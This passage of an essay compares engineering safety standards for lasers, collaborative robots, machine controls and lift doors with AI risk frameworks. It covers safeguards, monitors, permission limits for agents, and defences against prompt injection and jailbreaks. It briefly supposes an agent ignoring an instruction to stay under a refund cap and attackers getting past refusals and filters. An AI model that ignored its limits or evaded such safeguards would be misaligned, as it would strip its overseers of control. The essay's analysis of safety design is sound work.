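Removing the key from the key switch shuts off access to the beam, and a password can serve as the key. The beam stop blocks or weakens the beam. The remote connector lets the owner wire the laser to an outside control, such as a switch on the door of the room, although hand-held battery lasers in Class 3B do not need one. An emission warning is a light or sound that shows when the laser is on. Class 3R lasers also need one if their beams are invisible. A manual reset keeps a Class 4 laser from restarting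 by itself after a power cut or an open door stops it.

Whether a panel needs an interlock depends on the product's class and the light behind the panel. For panels that people open during use or maintenance, a Class 1 or Class 2 product needs an interlock if opening the panel would expose them to light of Class 3R or above. Products in higher classes need one only if the light would be Class 3B or above.

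Most buyers need to know little of this. BSI's users' guide, also called *Safety of laser products*, advises that following the label and the manufacturer's instructions is normally enough for Classes 1, 2 and 3R. Schulmeister argues that without the classes, employers would have to analyse every distance sensor and miniature projector in the building, which is unrealistic.

Class labels work as shorthand only while everyone means the same thing by them. The 2014 edition of the laser safety standard relaxed many of the limits for pulsed lasers, so some unchanged products moved from Class 3B to 3R, or from 3R to 2. European workplace law still used the older exposure limits in 2017, and Schulmeister could only hope that inspectors would accept the new classes. Each AI company writes its own thresholds, and Anthropic changed its thresholds several times in 2026 alone. Customers do not yet have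 a common scale for comparing OpenAI's "High" with one of Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels.

### A Class 1 product with a Class 4 laser inside

A laser product's class depends on how much light people can reach, which can be far less than the laser produces. An engraving machine might contain a 5-watt green laser, ten times the upper limit of Class 3B. If its housing lets out no more than 0.39 milliwatts, about one part in 13,000, the machine can be a Class 1 product, like a laser too weak to hurt anyone. The standard calls such a machine an *embedded* laser product.

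The machine qualifies for the lower class only if the manufacturer builds in safeguards against exposure to the beam. The lid needs an interlock that cuts the beam when someone lifts it. If a mirror could slip and send the beam into the wall of the housing, the wall must withstand it without anyone intervening, or a detector must stop the beam before it burns through. If a technician needs to override the interlock, the machine must give a visible or audible warning, and normally the override cannot stay on once the panel is back in place. A panel that comes off only for repairs needs no interlock if it takes a tool to open, but it carries a label warning of Class 4 radiation "when open".

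Although the engraver and the weak laser are in the same class, the standard sets different requirements for them. A laser that stays within the Class 1 limit even during repairs and after a failure is exempt from the rules on housings, labels and instructions, but the engraver has to meet them. In the terms of ISO 12100, the weak laser is inherently safe, while the engraver depends on guards.

### Classifying AI before or after its safeguards

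OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) required the company to rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cybersecurity and persuasion. Staff were to test and score versions without safeguards, some of them specially trained for misuse, and then repeat the tests with safeguards in place. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with its safeguards on, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below.

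OpenAI (2025) repeated this rule in a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments. Two months later, its new framework replaced the score with a judgement about whether the safeguards were good enough. The High and Critical levels now describe what a model can do before safeguards. OpenAI could therefore release Astra as a Critical model, whereas the old rule would have required safeguards that lowered Astra's score to medium.

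The old score with safeguards on is the closest AI equivalent of a laser class. It measures what users can get out of the product, and developers can lower it with better safeguards of their own choosing. But a low score might belong to a weak model or to a very dangerous one behind good filters, just as Class 1 covers both the weak laser and the engraver.

A test modelled on the laser standard would count only some safeguards when assigning a model's class. In February 2025, OpenAI listed refusals, data redaction, usage policies, monitoring and enforcement among its safeguards for released models. Refusals and data redaction could lower a model's class if they held up in testing, but a usage policy could not, because it relies on users behaving well, like a notice not to remove a filter. Monitoring would count only if it stopped a dangerous answer automatically and in time, which suspending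 the account the next day would not do.

The gap between the two scores matters most when someone gets past the safeguards. Opening the engraver and defeating its interlock exposes the full 5-watt beam. Stealing a model's weights has a similar effect, since the thief can run the model without the company's filters and monitors and retrain it not to refuse. The laser standard covers a similar case. If people can remove a laser from its housing and run it simply by plugging it in, the laser must meet the requirements of its own class, whatever the class of the product around it. OpenAI applied the same logic in 2023 when it tied security against theft to the score without safeguards, to prevent people from getting around the safeguards by stealing the model.

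Publishing a model's weights is like selling a laser without its housing. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta's framework accounted for this by basing the risk level partly on whether Meta planned to keep the model closed, release it to a few users or publish the weights.

Classifying a model by its capability avoids false comfort, because the rating still holds if the model is stolen or a filter fails. Even before there are safeguards to test, the rating can show that a company needs to start building them. But it does not measure how good the safeguards are, so two companies with equally capable models get the same level even if one has much stronger safeguards. As models improve, more of them will reach the top level, and the label will then do little to distinguish them.

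The Forum's solution uses two thresholds in sequence. A capability threshold determines whether a model needs stronger safeguards, and a threshold for training or deployment then determines whether those safeguards are good enough. This is sensible, but developers have defined the capabilities in more detail than the standard for deployment. They decide whether to deploy by weighing capability tests, the expected effect of the safeguards and society's ability to cope. Laser manufacturers do nearly the reverse. They measure the radiation that leaves the housing, and describe the laser inside on a label and in the manual. To get the full benefit of laser classes, an AI developer would have to rate each model both with and without its safeguards, as OpenAI's 2023 scorecard was designed to do.

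### Fixing the number of safeguards

A class can also describe the hazard inside a product and still set definite requirements. IEC 62368-1, a standard for audio, video and computer equipment, sorts energy sources such as electrical circuits, hot surfaces and moving parts into three classes. People may feel class 1 energy, but it does not injure them, and it needs no safeguard. Class 2 energy can hurt but is unlikely to injure, and an ordinary user needs one safeguard against it. Class 3 energy can injure, and requires two safeguards or a single reinforced one. The mains supply inside a television is class 3, so a second layer of insulation still protects the viewer if the first fails.

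An AI policy could work the same way, requiring refusals alone at one capability level and refusals plus a separate filter at the next. Inspectors could easily check such a rule. But counting safeguards makes sense only if they are unlikely to fail together. Two layers of insulation rarely fail for the same reason, whereas a single prompt might get past both a model's refusals and a filter built from a similar model.

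### Cliffs and broad labels

The rules change abruptly at the boundary between classes. A continuous green laser of 4.9 milliwatts is in Class 3R, and one of 5.1 milliwatts is in Class 3B. The difference in danger is tiny, yet only the stronger laser needs a key switch and a beam stop. BSI warns against treating the exposure limits as "precisely defined dividing lines between safe and dangerous levels". A manufacturer whose laser is just over a limit can harmlessly reduce its power a little, although some sellers of laser pointers mislabel them instead. AI developers can seldom reduce a model's abilities so precisely, and they have a strong incentive to interpret an uncertain result as just below the limit.

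Class 4, the top laser class, starts at half a watt and has no upper limit, so a 1-watt laser and a 10-kilowatt metal cutter need the same built-in controls. Any further safeguards depend on other standards and on an assessment of each installation. Such a broad top class is a more serious problem for AI, because the most capable models are all approaching the top levels, where Anthropic and OpenAI at first left the safeguards largely undefined.

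A single label also has to cover many uses. BSI gives the example of a powerful laser, perhaps Class 3B or 4, on a factory ceiling that projects a line onto the work below. It may be harmless to people on the floor but dangerous to someone on a ladder cleaning its window. A label can also understate the danger. The Class 1 limits for long exposures assume that the eye keeps moving, so even a Class 1 beam could injure the eye of an anaesthetised patient. The 2014 edition added Class 1C for one special case, devices such as hair removers that emit a strong beam only against the skin. Manufacturers can use this class only where a separate product standard sets the detailed rules.

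AI models have far more uses than lasers, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that capability thresholds alone may not account for how people use a system after its release. A hospital might use a model only to summarise records, while a software company lets the same model run code and browse the internet. Safeguards that depend only on the model's class would be either too strict for the hospital or too weak for the software company.

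## The case for limiting what reaches people: force limits on collaborative robots

Standards for collaborative robots set limits for each job a robot does. The same arm might work beside people without a fence while it packs boxes of tissues, but need a fence to handle hot metal bolts. Designers have to work out how hard the arm, its tool or its load could press on somebody in each job, and keep the force within what a human body can tolerate. The matching proposal for AI would set limits for each deployment of a model.

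### Limiting effects instead of ability

The strongest argument for this approach is that it works even if nobody understands the controller. A robot arm may run a fixed program or a neural network that its makers cannot fully interpret. If a separate safety system keeps the arm from striking a hand with more than 280 newtons, that maximum applies in both cases. Engineers can later install a more capable controller and keep the same limit, because the limit depends on what a hand can tolerate.

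A limit on effects does not depend on capability tests like the ones that left Anthropic unsure about biology. It also covers causes that nobody thought of, because it applies whether a typo in a program or a strange decision by a neural network sends a robot arm into someone's ribs.

For this to work, the limit has to hold however the controller behaves. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance, allows testers measuring contact forces to count only limits that the manufacturer has designated as safety functions, which have to meet a set standard of reliability. Testers must switch off any other limit on force or speed, or assume the worst case, even if the controller usually moves the robot gently. The guide also requires that no one be able to change the safety limits in a way that creates a hazard.

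### From one limit to a map of the body

ISO (2006) published the first edition of ISO 10218-1, its safety standard for industrial robots, in June 2006. Robotics papers usually cite it for two fixed limits on collaborative robots: 80 watts of mechanical power or 150 newtons of static force. A single force limit suits few parts of the body. Under the figures ISO adopted later, 150 newtons is more than twice the limit for a clamped face but well below the limit for a thigh.

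Robinson (2023) explains in *Be on guard for cobot safety* that the 2011 edition left the limits to a risk assessment. This allowed for differences between jobs, but somebody still had to find out how much force a hand can take. That was often the integrator, the company that fits a robot with tools and installs it for a particular job. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) complain in *New standards for industrial robots* that the old edition demanded a rigorous assessment but often did not indicate which measures to adopt.

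In 2016, ISO published a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, that sets numerical limits on force and pressure for twelve regions of the body. These limits apply to *power and force limiting*, in which the robot may keep moving when people are within reach because any contact will stay below the limits. The specification also describes three other methods of collaboration, in which the robot stops when someone enters its space, slows down and keeps its distance, or moves only while a person guides it by hand.

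The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbed most of this specification and changed the vocabulary. Its part for integrators, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), does not use the term "collaborative robot". Only an *application* can be collaborative, and the application includes the tool, the workpiece and the program for the task. The change addresses a danger described in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), that people who believe such robots are inherently safe may not control them properly.

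The new edition does have one label for the robot itself. A *Class I* robot must meet three conditions:

- Its moving parts weigh 10 kilograms or less.
- It can press with no more than 50 newtons.
- The point where its tool works can move no faster than 250 millimetres per second.

Every other robot is *Class II*. The Class I limits apply to the most the arm can physically do without any safety function, so a strong arm with a software speed limit does not qualify. Ferraro and colleagues calculate that 50 newtons on the smallest permitted test area, half a square centimetre, produces a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre. Both figures are below the level at which pain begins anywhere on the body. A Class I robot is therefore like a weak laser that is safe without its housing, and its safety functions may use less reliable controls. But IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial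 robots* expects the vast majority of robots to be Class II, so most collaborative applications will still depend on limits set for each job.

### Pain, bruises and a factor of two

The limits come from several kinds of evidence. The pressure limits are based on a study that DGUV commissioned at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a blunt metal plunger against 100 volunteers at 29 points on the body, slowly increasing the load until pressure turned into pain. The limit for each point is the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the volunteers had begun to feel pain at or below it. Contact at the limit will therefore hurt most people slightly, and the safety margin is the gap between the first pain and an injury.

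The force limits are based on injury severity. DGUV's research institute reviewed 180 published sources to find forces that cause only injuries below the mildest grade on a standard medical injury scale. DGUV's *Occupational safety at workplaces involving collaborative robots* (2010) describes an earlier stage of this work, in which staff analysed documented injuries and the loads that caused them, then checked the quality of the data against their own measurements.

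Both sets of limits are for *quasi-static* contact, in which a robot clamps a body part that cannot move away. The body tolerates more in *transient* contact, a brief impact from which the person can recoil, and ISO generally doubles the limits for these impacts. DGUV traces this doubling to two earlier papers and notes that the literature usually supports a higher factor.

| Body region | Clamping force (N) | Impact force (N) | Clamping pressure (N/cm²) |
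|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | No increase | 110–130 |
| Face | 65 | No increase | 110 |
| Neck | 150 | 300 | 140–210 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 120–170 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 280 | 190–300 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 440 | 220–250 |

No such allowance applies to the head. DGUV tells designers to lay out the workplace so that the robot cannot touch anyone's head, even under foreseeable misuse. If they cannot rule out head contact entirely, they have to minimize and measure it. The robot must never touch the eyes or larynx.

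The robot must stay within both the force limit and the pressure limit. A padded arm may spread its force so widely that the pressure is trivial, but still push hard enough to damage deeper tissue or knock someone over. A narrow metal edge can exceed the pressure limit with a small force.

These figures look more exact than the evidence behind them. ISO acknowledged this in the introduction to *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016) and expected the values to change. Later experiments have tested more people and other kinds of contact. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* reports tests on 112 people at 28 points on the body. It finds that men and women have different pain thresholds in some regions, so a single limit for those regions protects one sex better than the other. Han and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of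 force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, measured pain from real impacts, which the Mainz study did not cover. However, they tested only two points on 37 adults aged 19 to 32, which provides little evidence about factory workers in their sixties.

### How a force limit becomes a speed limit

A robot's controller must limit the robot's speed before any collision, so that the force will be acceptable if one happens. ISO calculates this speed limit from a simple model in which the robot and the body part are two masses and the flesh between them is a spring.

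Suppose a robot of mass *m_R*, moving at speed *v*, hits a stationary body part of mass *m_H*. The flesh compresses until the two are moving together. Momentum is conserved, so their shared speed at that moment is *m_R v* / (*m_R* + *m_H*). They now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the impact, and the difference is:

½ μ *v*², where μ = *m_R m_H* / (*m_R* + *m_H*)

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. The missing energy has gone into the compressed flesh. A spring of stiffness *k* that pushes back with force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit:

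*v* = *F* / √(μ*k*)

Zanella and colleagues point out that it makes no difference whether the robot then bounces off or stays in contact, because the force has already peaked.

These are *effective* masses, the share of the robot and the person that takes part in the collision. ISO estimates the robot's as half its moving parts plus its load, so an arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 5-kilogram load counts as 15 kilograms. For a free impact by this arm on a hand and on a chest, the calculation is:

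| | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Force limit, *F* | 280 N | 280 N |
| Stiffness, *k* | 75 N/mm | 25 N/mm |
| Effective mass, *m_H* | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
| Reduced mass, μ | 0.58 kg | 10.9 kg |
| Energy stored in the flesh | 0.52 J | 1.57 J |
| Highest speed, *v* | 1.35 m/s | 0.54 m/s |

The chest is softer than the hand and can absorb three times as much energy, but the robot has to move at less than half the speed near the chest. This is because the arm knocks the light hand aside, whereas the chest stays in place and absorbs most of the impact. At 1.35 metres per second, the arm has about 13.6 joules of kinetic energy, but only about half a joule goes into squeezing the hand.

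Under the formula, halving the arm's effective mass would raise the speed limit for the chest by about 30 per cent, but the limit for the hand by only about 2 per cent. The limit for the head is far lower. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) reprints the values for the forehead as a maximum force of 130 newtons, a stiffness of 150 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 4.4 kilograms. With these values, the 15-kilogram arm could move at only about 0.18 metres per second.

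### A knife in the gripper

If the same arm picks up a kitchen knife, its mass, motors and program stay almost the same, and the formula still predicts a force of 280 newtons on a hand at 1.35 metres per second. But that force now acts through the edge of the blade. If the edge is 0.1 millimetres wide and touches the back of the hand along one centimetre, the contact area is 0.01 square centimetres. The pressure is then 28,000 newtons per square centimetre, compared with a limit of about 380 for a brief impact there.

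To meet the pressure limit, the blade could press with no more than 3.8 newtons, roughly the weight of two small apples. The permitted speed falls in proportion to the force, so the arm would have to slow to less than 2 centimetres per second. Even these limits are too high, because the Mainz tests pressed only a blunt plunger against volunteers, and a sliding blade can still cut a finger at very low speed.

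A robot that handles a knife needs protection beyond a force limit. DGUV suggests turning edges away from the operator, restricting where the arm can go, and adding guards if a risk remains. For example, the robot might keep the knife sheathed except over a chopping board that nobody can reach. If that is impractical, the robot needs a fence while it uses the knife, even though the same arm can hand out bread rolls without one. A Class I robot would need the same measures, since its 50 newtons are harmless only through a blunt surface.

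### Too lax and too strict

Some engineers criticise the limits as too loose and others as too strict. Zanella and colleagues think that ISO's method may understate the danger when a robot clamps someone, because it lowers the permitted force but still treats the body part as free to move. A hand trapped against a table cannot recoil, so the flesh absorbs all the robot's energy, and μ in the formula becomes the robot's full mass. For the 15-kilogram arm and the 140-newton clamping limit, ISO's method gives a maximum speed of 0.67 metres per second. Treating the hand as fixed gives 0.13 metres per second, about a fifth of that.

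The estimate of the robot's own mass is also crude. How heavy an arm feels in a collision depends on its posture and the direction of the blow. Half the moving mass is usually an overestimate, which makes the robot needlessly slow, but in some postures it is an underestimate, which lets the robot move too fast. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) concludes that the simple measures in the final draft of the 2025 edition could not guarantee safety for every collaborative robot. One of those measures treats any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe, but the forehead limit worked out above is lower than that.

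Other engineers mainly object to the lost speed. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) describes the resulting motions as still very slow. Zanella and colleagues quantify the loss for a light arm, the Franka Emika Panda. If engineers could be sure that the arm would hit only the abdomen and not trap anyone, they could run it at about 1.7 metres per second on average. When they don't know which part of the body it might hit, they have to assume a clamped face and limit the arm to 0.10 metres per second.

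The two complaints are compatible, since a rough formula can err in either direction. An obvious remedy is to give the robot cameras so that it can adjust its speed to the people around it. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes a system that does this with neural networks. But such a system loses part of the advantage of a fixed force limit, which, if set for the face, protects people even when the controller cannot locate them. If the limit rises when a network detects only hands, people's safety depends on the network being right.

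Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) funded a study of the draft limits in 2012, described in HSE's *Collision and injury criteria when working with collaborative robots*. As Robinson summarises it, the draft gave too little weight to behaviour, the organisation of work and how fast people move. ISO's formula uses the speed at which robot and person approach each other, so if a worker's hand is already moving towards the arm at 1 metre per second, the arm may move at only 0.35 metres per second. The draft limits also left out the frequency of injury, although a slight pinch forty times a shift is different from the same pinch once a year. HSE notes that these were the authors' opinions and not necessarily its policy.

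Defenders of the limits have a good reply on clamping. The formula is only used to choose a speed, and DGUV also expects measurements on the finished system unless experience already shows what the forces will be. Testers fix the measuring device in place so that, like a trapped hand, it cannot recoil. If the formula has allowed too much speed, the robot should fail the test, provided someone has chosen the right spot to measure. DGUV does accept a short initial peak up to the impact limit, which for the 15-kilogram arm would permit about 0.26 metres per second, still well below 0.67.

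DGUV's guide also covers some of the behaviour the HSE study found missing. It lists situations designers should expect, such as people reaching in by reflex, leaning over to watch, or catching a falling part. Anyone the robot traps must have a way to get free, and the owner should inspect the system every year because wear or a new program can change the forces. The guide says to minimise contact, but its limits do not depend on how often contact happens.

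DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes follow-up experiments with the Fraunhofer Institute to check the weakly supported figures taken from the literature. Researchers have sent the results to the standards committees for the next revision. The 2025 edition came too early to use them, and according to Zanella and colleagues it kept the 2016 limits unchanged. It did make other requirements clearer. In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025) says that the part for robot manufacturers now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the old edition. She led the work on the 2016 specification and works for Universal Robots, which makes collaborative robots.

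HSE sees no legal obstacle to these robots. HSE's *Britain’s health and safety regulator to create its first ever joint industry* (2026) says that fear of breaking the rules is holding businesses back, and announces guidance written jointly with industry. Companies may need help applying the limits even when a table lists them.

### Robots run by AI models

Force limits apply to AI most directly when a model controls a robot. The model sends commands to the arm, and a separate, simpler controller determines how much of each command reaches the motors.

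A *safety filter* is one way to enforce these limits. When the model sends a command, such as "move left at 2 metres per second", the filter checks whether the command would take the arm past the speed or energy limit. If it would, the filter changes the command only as much as needed, perhaps to 0.5 metres per second. The model can therefore do its task without having learned anything about human injuries.

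An *energy tank* is a fixed allowance of energy tracked by software. The software deducts whatever energy the model's commands put into the arm, and when the allowance runs out, the model can add no more. Zanella and colleagues describe an experiment in which a neural network learned a task by trial and error under such a limit. Because the limit is outside the network, it can protect people even during training, when the network's behaviour is most erratic.

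Designers can still start the energy tank too full. The robot then meets the mathematical conditions for stability, but the tank may never run low enough to stop a dangerous movement. Even a modest amount of energy can do harm if the arm releases it all at once, so the robot also needs a limit on power, the rate at which it delivers energy. Zanella and colleagues want more research on combining energy limits with AI decision-making. They note that present methods are often tailored to one task, which makes them awkward to use with a general-purpose model.

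A force limit also covers only one kind of harm. A kitchen robot could pour cleaning fluid into a saucepan without coming near 280 newtons. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* describes a check on commands that could catch this, but the check needs some understanding of what makes an action dangerous, which a force limit doesn't need. The industrial standard, ISO 10218, also wouldn't apply to a kitchen robot in a home, because it covers workplaces that the public cannot freely enter.

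### Permissions as the AI counterpart

Most AI agents act by calling software tools rather than by moving a robot arm. These tools let them read files, send messages, run programs or spend money. The closest counterpart to a force limit is limiting those tools in a way the model cannot change.

An online shop that uses an AI agent to handle refunds could let it read orders but not customers' full payment details. The payment system could reject any refund above £50 and cap total refunds at £1,000 a day. The shop could also block the agent from the internet outside its own systems and limit it to 100 messages an hour. If these controls work, the shop cannot lose more than £1,000 a day in mistaken refunds, however capable the agent's model is.

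The cap on a single refund is like a force limit on a robot. The daily cap restricts the total, as an energy limit does, and the hourly cap restricts the rate, as a power limit does. Restricting network access is like confining an arm to part of its workspace, which the 2025 robot standard lets designers do in software, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026). By analogy with DGUV's rule about safety functions, a safety assessment should count the payment system's block on refunds over £50, but not an instruction telling the model to stay under that amount, because the model might ignore it.

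Limits of this kind would help both the hospital and the software company, which use the same model in very different ways. The hospital could let the model read one patient's records at a time and give it no internet access. The software company could let it run code on an isolated computer, without the passwords to the systems its customers use. Neither would need to determine which capability level the model had reached.

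Several groups have proposed versions of this for AI agents. Their usual concern is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have at most two of three properties in any one session: handling untrusted material, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside world. If a job needs all three, a person should supervise. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails and can see the company's accounts would have no way to send the accounts to anyone.

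*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes finer controls. One model plans the work from the user's request alone, and another reads the untrusted material but cannot use any tools. Conventional software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that break a set policy, such as sending a confidential file to an address that appeared in a stranger's email. Because an attacker may still fool the model, the design is meant to limit what the attacker can do afterward. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra during testing followed the same principle.

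### When harm has no point of contact

A robot has to touch someone to injure them by force, so engineers know where to put the limit. A model's text and code, by contrast, do harm through other people and machines, often long after the model produces them.

The refund agent's limits work because money is easy to count and all of it passes through one payment system. The agent's messages are harder to control. A cap of 100 messages an hour restricts how many people the agent can mislead, but not how badly it misleads each one. It might tell a customer that a faulty heater is safe to use, and any injury would happen in the customer's home, where the shop has no controls. Nobody could run an equivalent of the Mainz study for messages, because the harm a message does depends on who reads it and what they do next.

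Code raises a similar problem. An agent may write a program on an isolated computer while staying within every limit. An engineer then approves the program and installs it on a server with access to a million customer accounts. The program now has the server's permissions, and a flaw in it can do far more damage than the agent could have done directly. To contain the effects, the company would have to track the code and limit it wherever it runs.

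Small effects can also add up even when each one stays within its limit. A company running 500 refund agents, each with a £1,000 allowance, could lose £500,000 in a day. A cap for the whole company can prevent this, but only if somebody has noticed that the agents draw on the same account. Robot standards have a related gap. Zanella and colleagues observe that limits designed for collisions do not cover prolonged or repeated contact, which can strain a worker's joints even if no single push is too hard.

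Some AI agents need dangerous permissions to do their jobs, just as some robots need knives. An agent that repairs a company's servers must be able to change them, and a limit tight enough to rule out serious damage would also rule out most repairs. A factory can put a fence around the robot to keep people away from the knife, but a company can't keep the agent's changes away from its servers permanently, because after testing them on a copy it eventually has to apply them to the real ones.

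Permission limits are weakest against the harm that capability thresholds were first written to address, which is a model helping a novice make a biological weapon. The model can do this without network access, a budget or tools, just by answering questions, and a single correct answer may be enough. The developer has to recognise the dangerous answer and withhold it, or keep the knowledge out of the model.

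## The case for matching reliability to risk: machinery controls and safety cases

A paper-cutting guillotine clamps the stack with a bar that can break bones, then cuts it with a knife that can sever a hand. The operator reaches under both for every new stack. A knife too weak to injure anyone would also be too weak to cut the paper, so the operator's safety depends on the controls keeping the knife still whenever a hand could be under it.

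Safety engineers deal with a hazard like this by making the controls more reliable and showing that they are. The same approach could suit AI where limits on permissions fall short. It would leave the model's abilities alone and, as the possible harm gets worse, require stronger evidence that the safeguards work.

### Rating the risk

ISO 13849-1 is the main standard for the parts of a machine's controls that protect people. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) surveyed 715 people at machine makers and users in 2012 and 2013, and 90 per cent were using it. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e*, a guide to the standard's 2015 edition, uses the guillotine as its main example.

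The designer first lists the machine's *safety functions*, the things its controls must do to protect people, such as stopping the knife when someone reaches through a light curtain. For each function, the designer considers what could happen without it and answers three questions:

- How severe is the injury? A crushed finger that heals counts as slight, while death or the loss of a limb counts as serious.
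- How often is someone exposed? Exposure is frequent if people reach into the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, or spend more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there.
- Can the person avoid the harm? People often can if the machine moves slowly and they have room to step back.

A branching diagram called the *risk graph* turns the answers into a required performance level, from a to e. The mildest answers give level a. Frequent exposure raises the requirement by one level, almost no chance of escape raises it by another, and serious injury raises it by two. The guillotine's falling knife gets the worst answer to all three questions, so the controls that stop it must reach level e.

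The designer may go one level lower if a dangerous event is unlikely, for instance because similar machines have had few accidents. But the new machine's level may not fall below that of the similar machines, and similar guillotines already have level e controls. DGUV points out that a good record does not show that the existing safeguards are excessive, since accidents may be rare because of them. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it relaxed its filters after they had prevented serious misuse for a year.

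### What each level allows

Each level specifies a range for how often a safety function may fail dangerously, meaning that it no longer protects anyone. A faulty switch that stops the machine for no reason does not count as a dangerous failure.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures per year across 1,000 machines | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 20 to 200 | None |
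| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 6 to 20 | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 to 6 | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 to 2 | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 to 0.2 | 3 |

The yearly figures assume that each of the 1,000 machines runs for 2,000 hours a year, or 2 million hours in total. At level d, a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour gives between 0.2 and 2 failures a year across all the machines. Many of these would hurt nobody, since a door switch can fail when no one is near the machine, but the next person to open the door would have no protection.

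The safety integrity levels come from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. Its top level, 4, is for risks higher than those of machinery. For a safety function needed no more than once a year, IEC 61508 measures reliability by the probability that the function fails when needed, instead of an hourly failure rate. An emergency shutdown of an AI training run might fall into this group, but a filter that checks every answer would not, because it is in constant use.

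A safety function is less reliable than any of its parts, because their failure rates add up. Suppose opening a guard door must stop two motors. If the door switch fails at 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the control unit at 10⁻⁷ and each motor's drive at 3 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 9 × 10⁻⁷, just inside level d. With five motors it would be 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is only level c. DGUV advises designers to count only the motors that could hurt someone at that door. An AI safeguard can also have several parts that must all work, such as a detector that spots a suspicious conversation, an alert that reaches the right person and a person who acts on it.

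### Two switches and a test

Designers can reach the higher levels with better components, but they often use *redundancy*, a second part that takes over if the first fails. Redundancy helps more if someone finds out about the first failure.

Suppose a single door switch fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once in 50 years of ordinary use. This puts it on the border between levels a and b. The designer adds an identical second switch, and the machine stops if either one detects an open door. If nobody tests them, the first failure stays hidden because the other switch still stops the machine. Over 20 years, or 40,000 hours of use, each switch has about a 33 per cent chance of failing, so the chance that both fail is about 11 per cent. That averages 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, enough for level c.

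Now suppose the controls test both switches at the start of every eight-hour shift and stop the machine if either is faulty. Someone is left unprotected only if both switches fail in the same shift. The chance of this is (8 × 10⁻⁵)², or 6.4 × 10⁻⁹ per shift, which is 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. With these tests, the same two switches are far more reliable than level e requires.

This calculation assumes that the switches fail independently. If 2 per cent of failures disable both at once, perhaps because metal dust gets into them, shared failures alone occur at 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The pair then drops to level d, and a shared failure is 250 times as likely as two independent failures coinciding. For designs with redundancy or regular testing, ISO 13849-1 therefore requires designers to separately score their precautions against shared causes such as dirt, overheating and short circuits, and to reach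 at least 65 points out of 100.

The same arithmetic applies to a model's refusals and a separate filter. Astra's refusals let through 8.5 per cent of jailbreak prompts in OpenAI's tests. Adding a filter that missed 2 per cent of the same prompts would cut the combined miss rate to 0.17 per cent if the two layers' mistakes were unrelated, but only to 2 per cent if every prompt that got past the filter also got past the model's refusals. A developer who tests each layer separately cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth.

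### Trading energy for protection in a lift door

Some standards let a machine carry more energy if it has a working safeguard. Automatic lift doors are one example. According to LEIA's *Lift door passenger protection devices* (2018), a notice from the British lift industry's association, standards for new lifts have long limited the doors' closing force and impact, and required a device, such as a single light beam, that reopens the doors when someone is in the way.

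Avire's *EN 81-20 Standards for Lift Light Curtains* sets out the current European rule. A closing door and the parts fixed to it may carry up to 10 joules of kinetic energy, calculated at the door's average speed, which is about what a one-kilogram bag of sugar gains by falling one metre. A detector must reopen the door when a person crosses the entrance and must pick up objects as small as 50 millimetres across. If the detector fails or someone switches it off, the limit drops to 4 joules and the lift must sound a warning while the door closes.

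Rearranging the formula for kinetic energy gives the permitted speed, *v* = √(2*E*/*m*). For a 100-kilogram door, the limits are:

- With a working detector: √(20/100) ≈ 0.45 metres per second.
- Without one: √(8/100) ≈ 0.28 metres per second.

The door takes about 2.2 seconds to cross a one-metre opening at the higher speed and 3.5 seconds at the lower one. A working detector gives the building's owner a faster lift, so the owner has a reason to repair the detector when it breaks.

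Under the American code that Avire reproduces, the lift also has to test its detector each time the door is fully open, before the door starts to close. If the test fails, the door automatically closes more slowly, so protecting passengers does not depend on a technician noticing the fault. Even at full speed the door carries little energy, which limits the harm if the detector fails just after passing its test.

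An AI company could give an agent similar rules. While a monitor was working, the agent could change files on the company's servers. If the monitor failed, the agent would automatically lose that permission and could only read them. For a chatbot, the fallback might be a weaker model that answers while the filter is down. Both rules would limit the system's effects and test the safeguard, without requiring a precise estimate of how often the safeguard fails.

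### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

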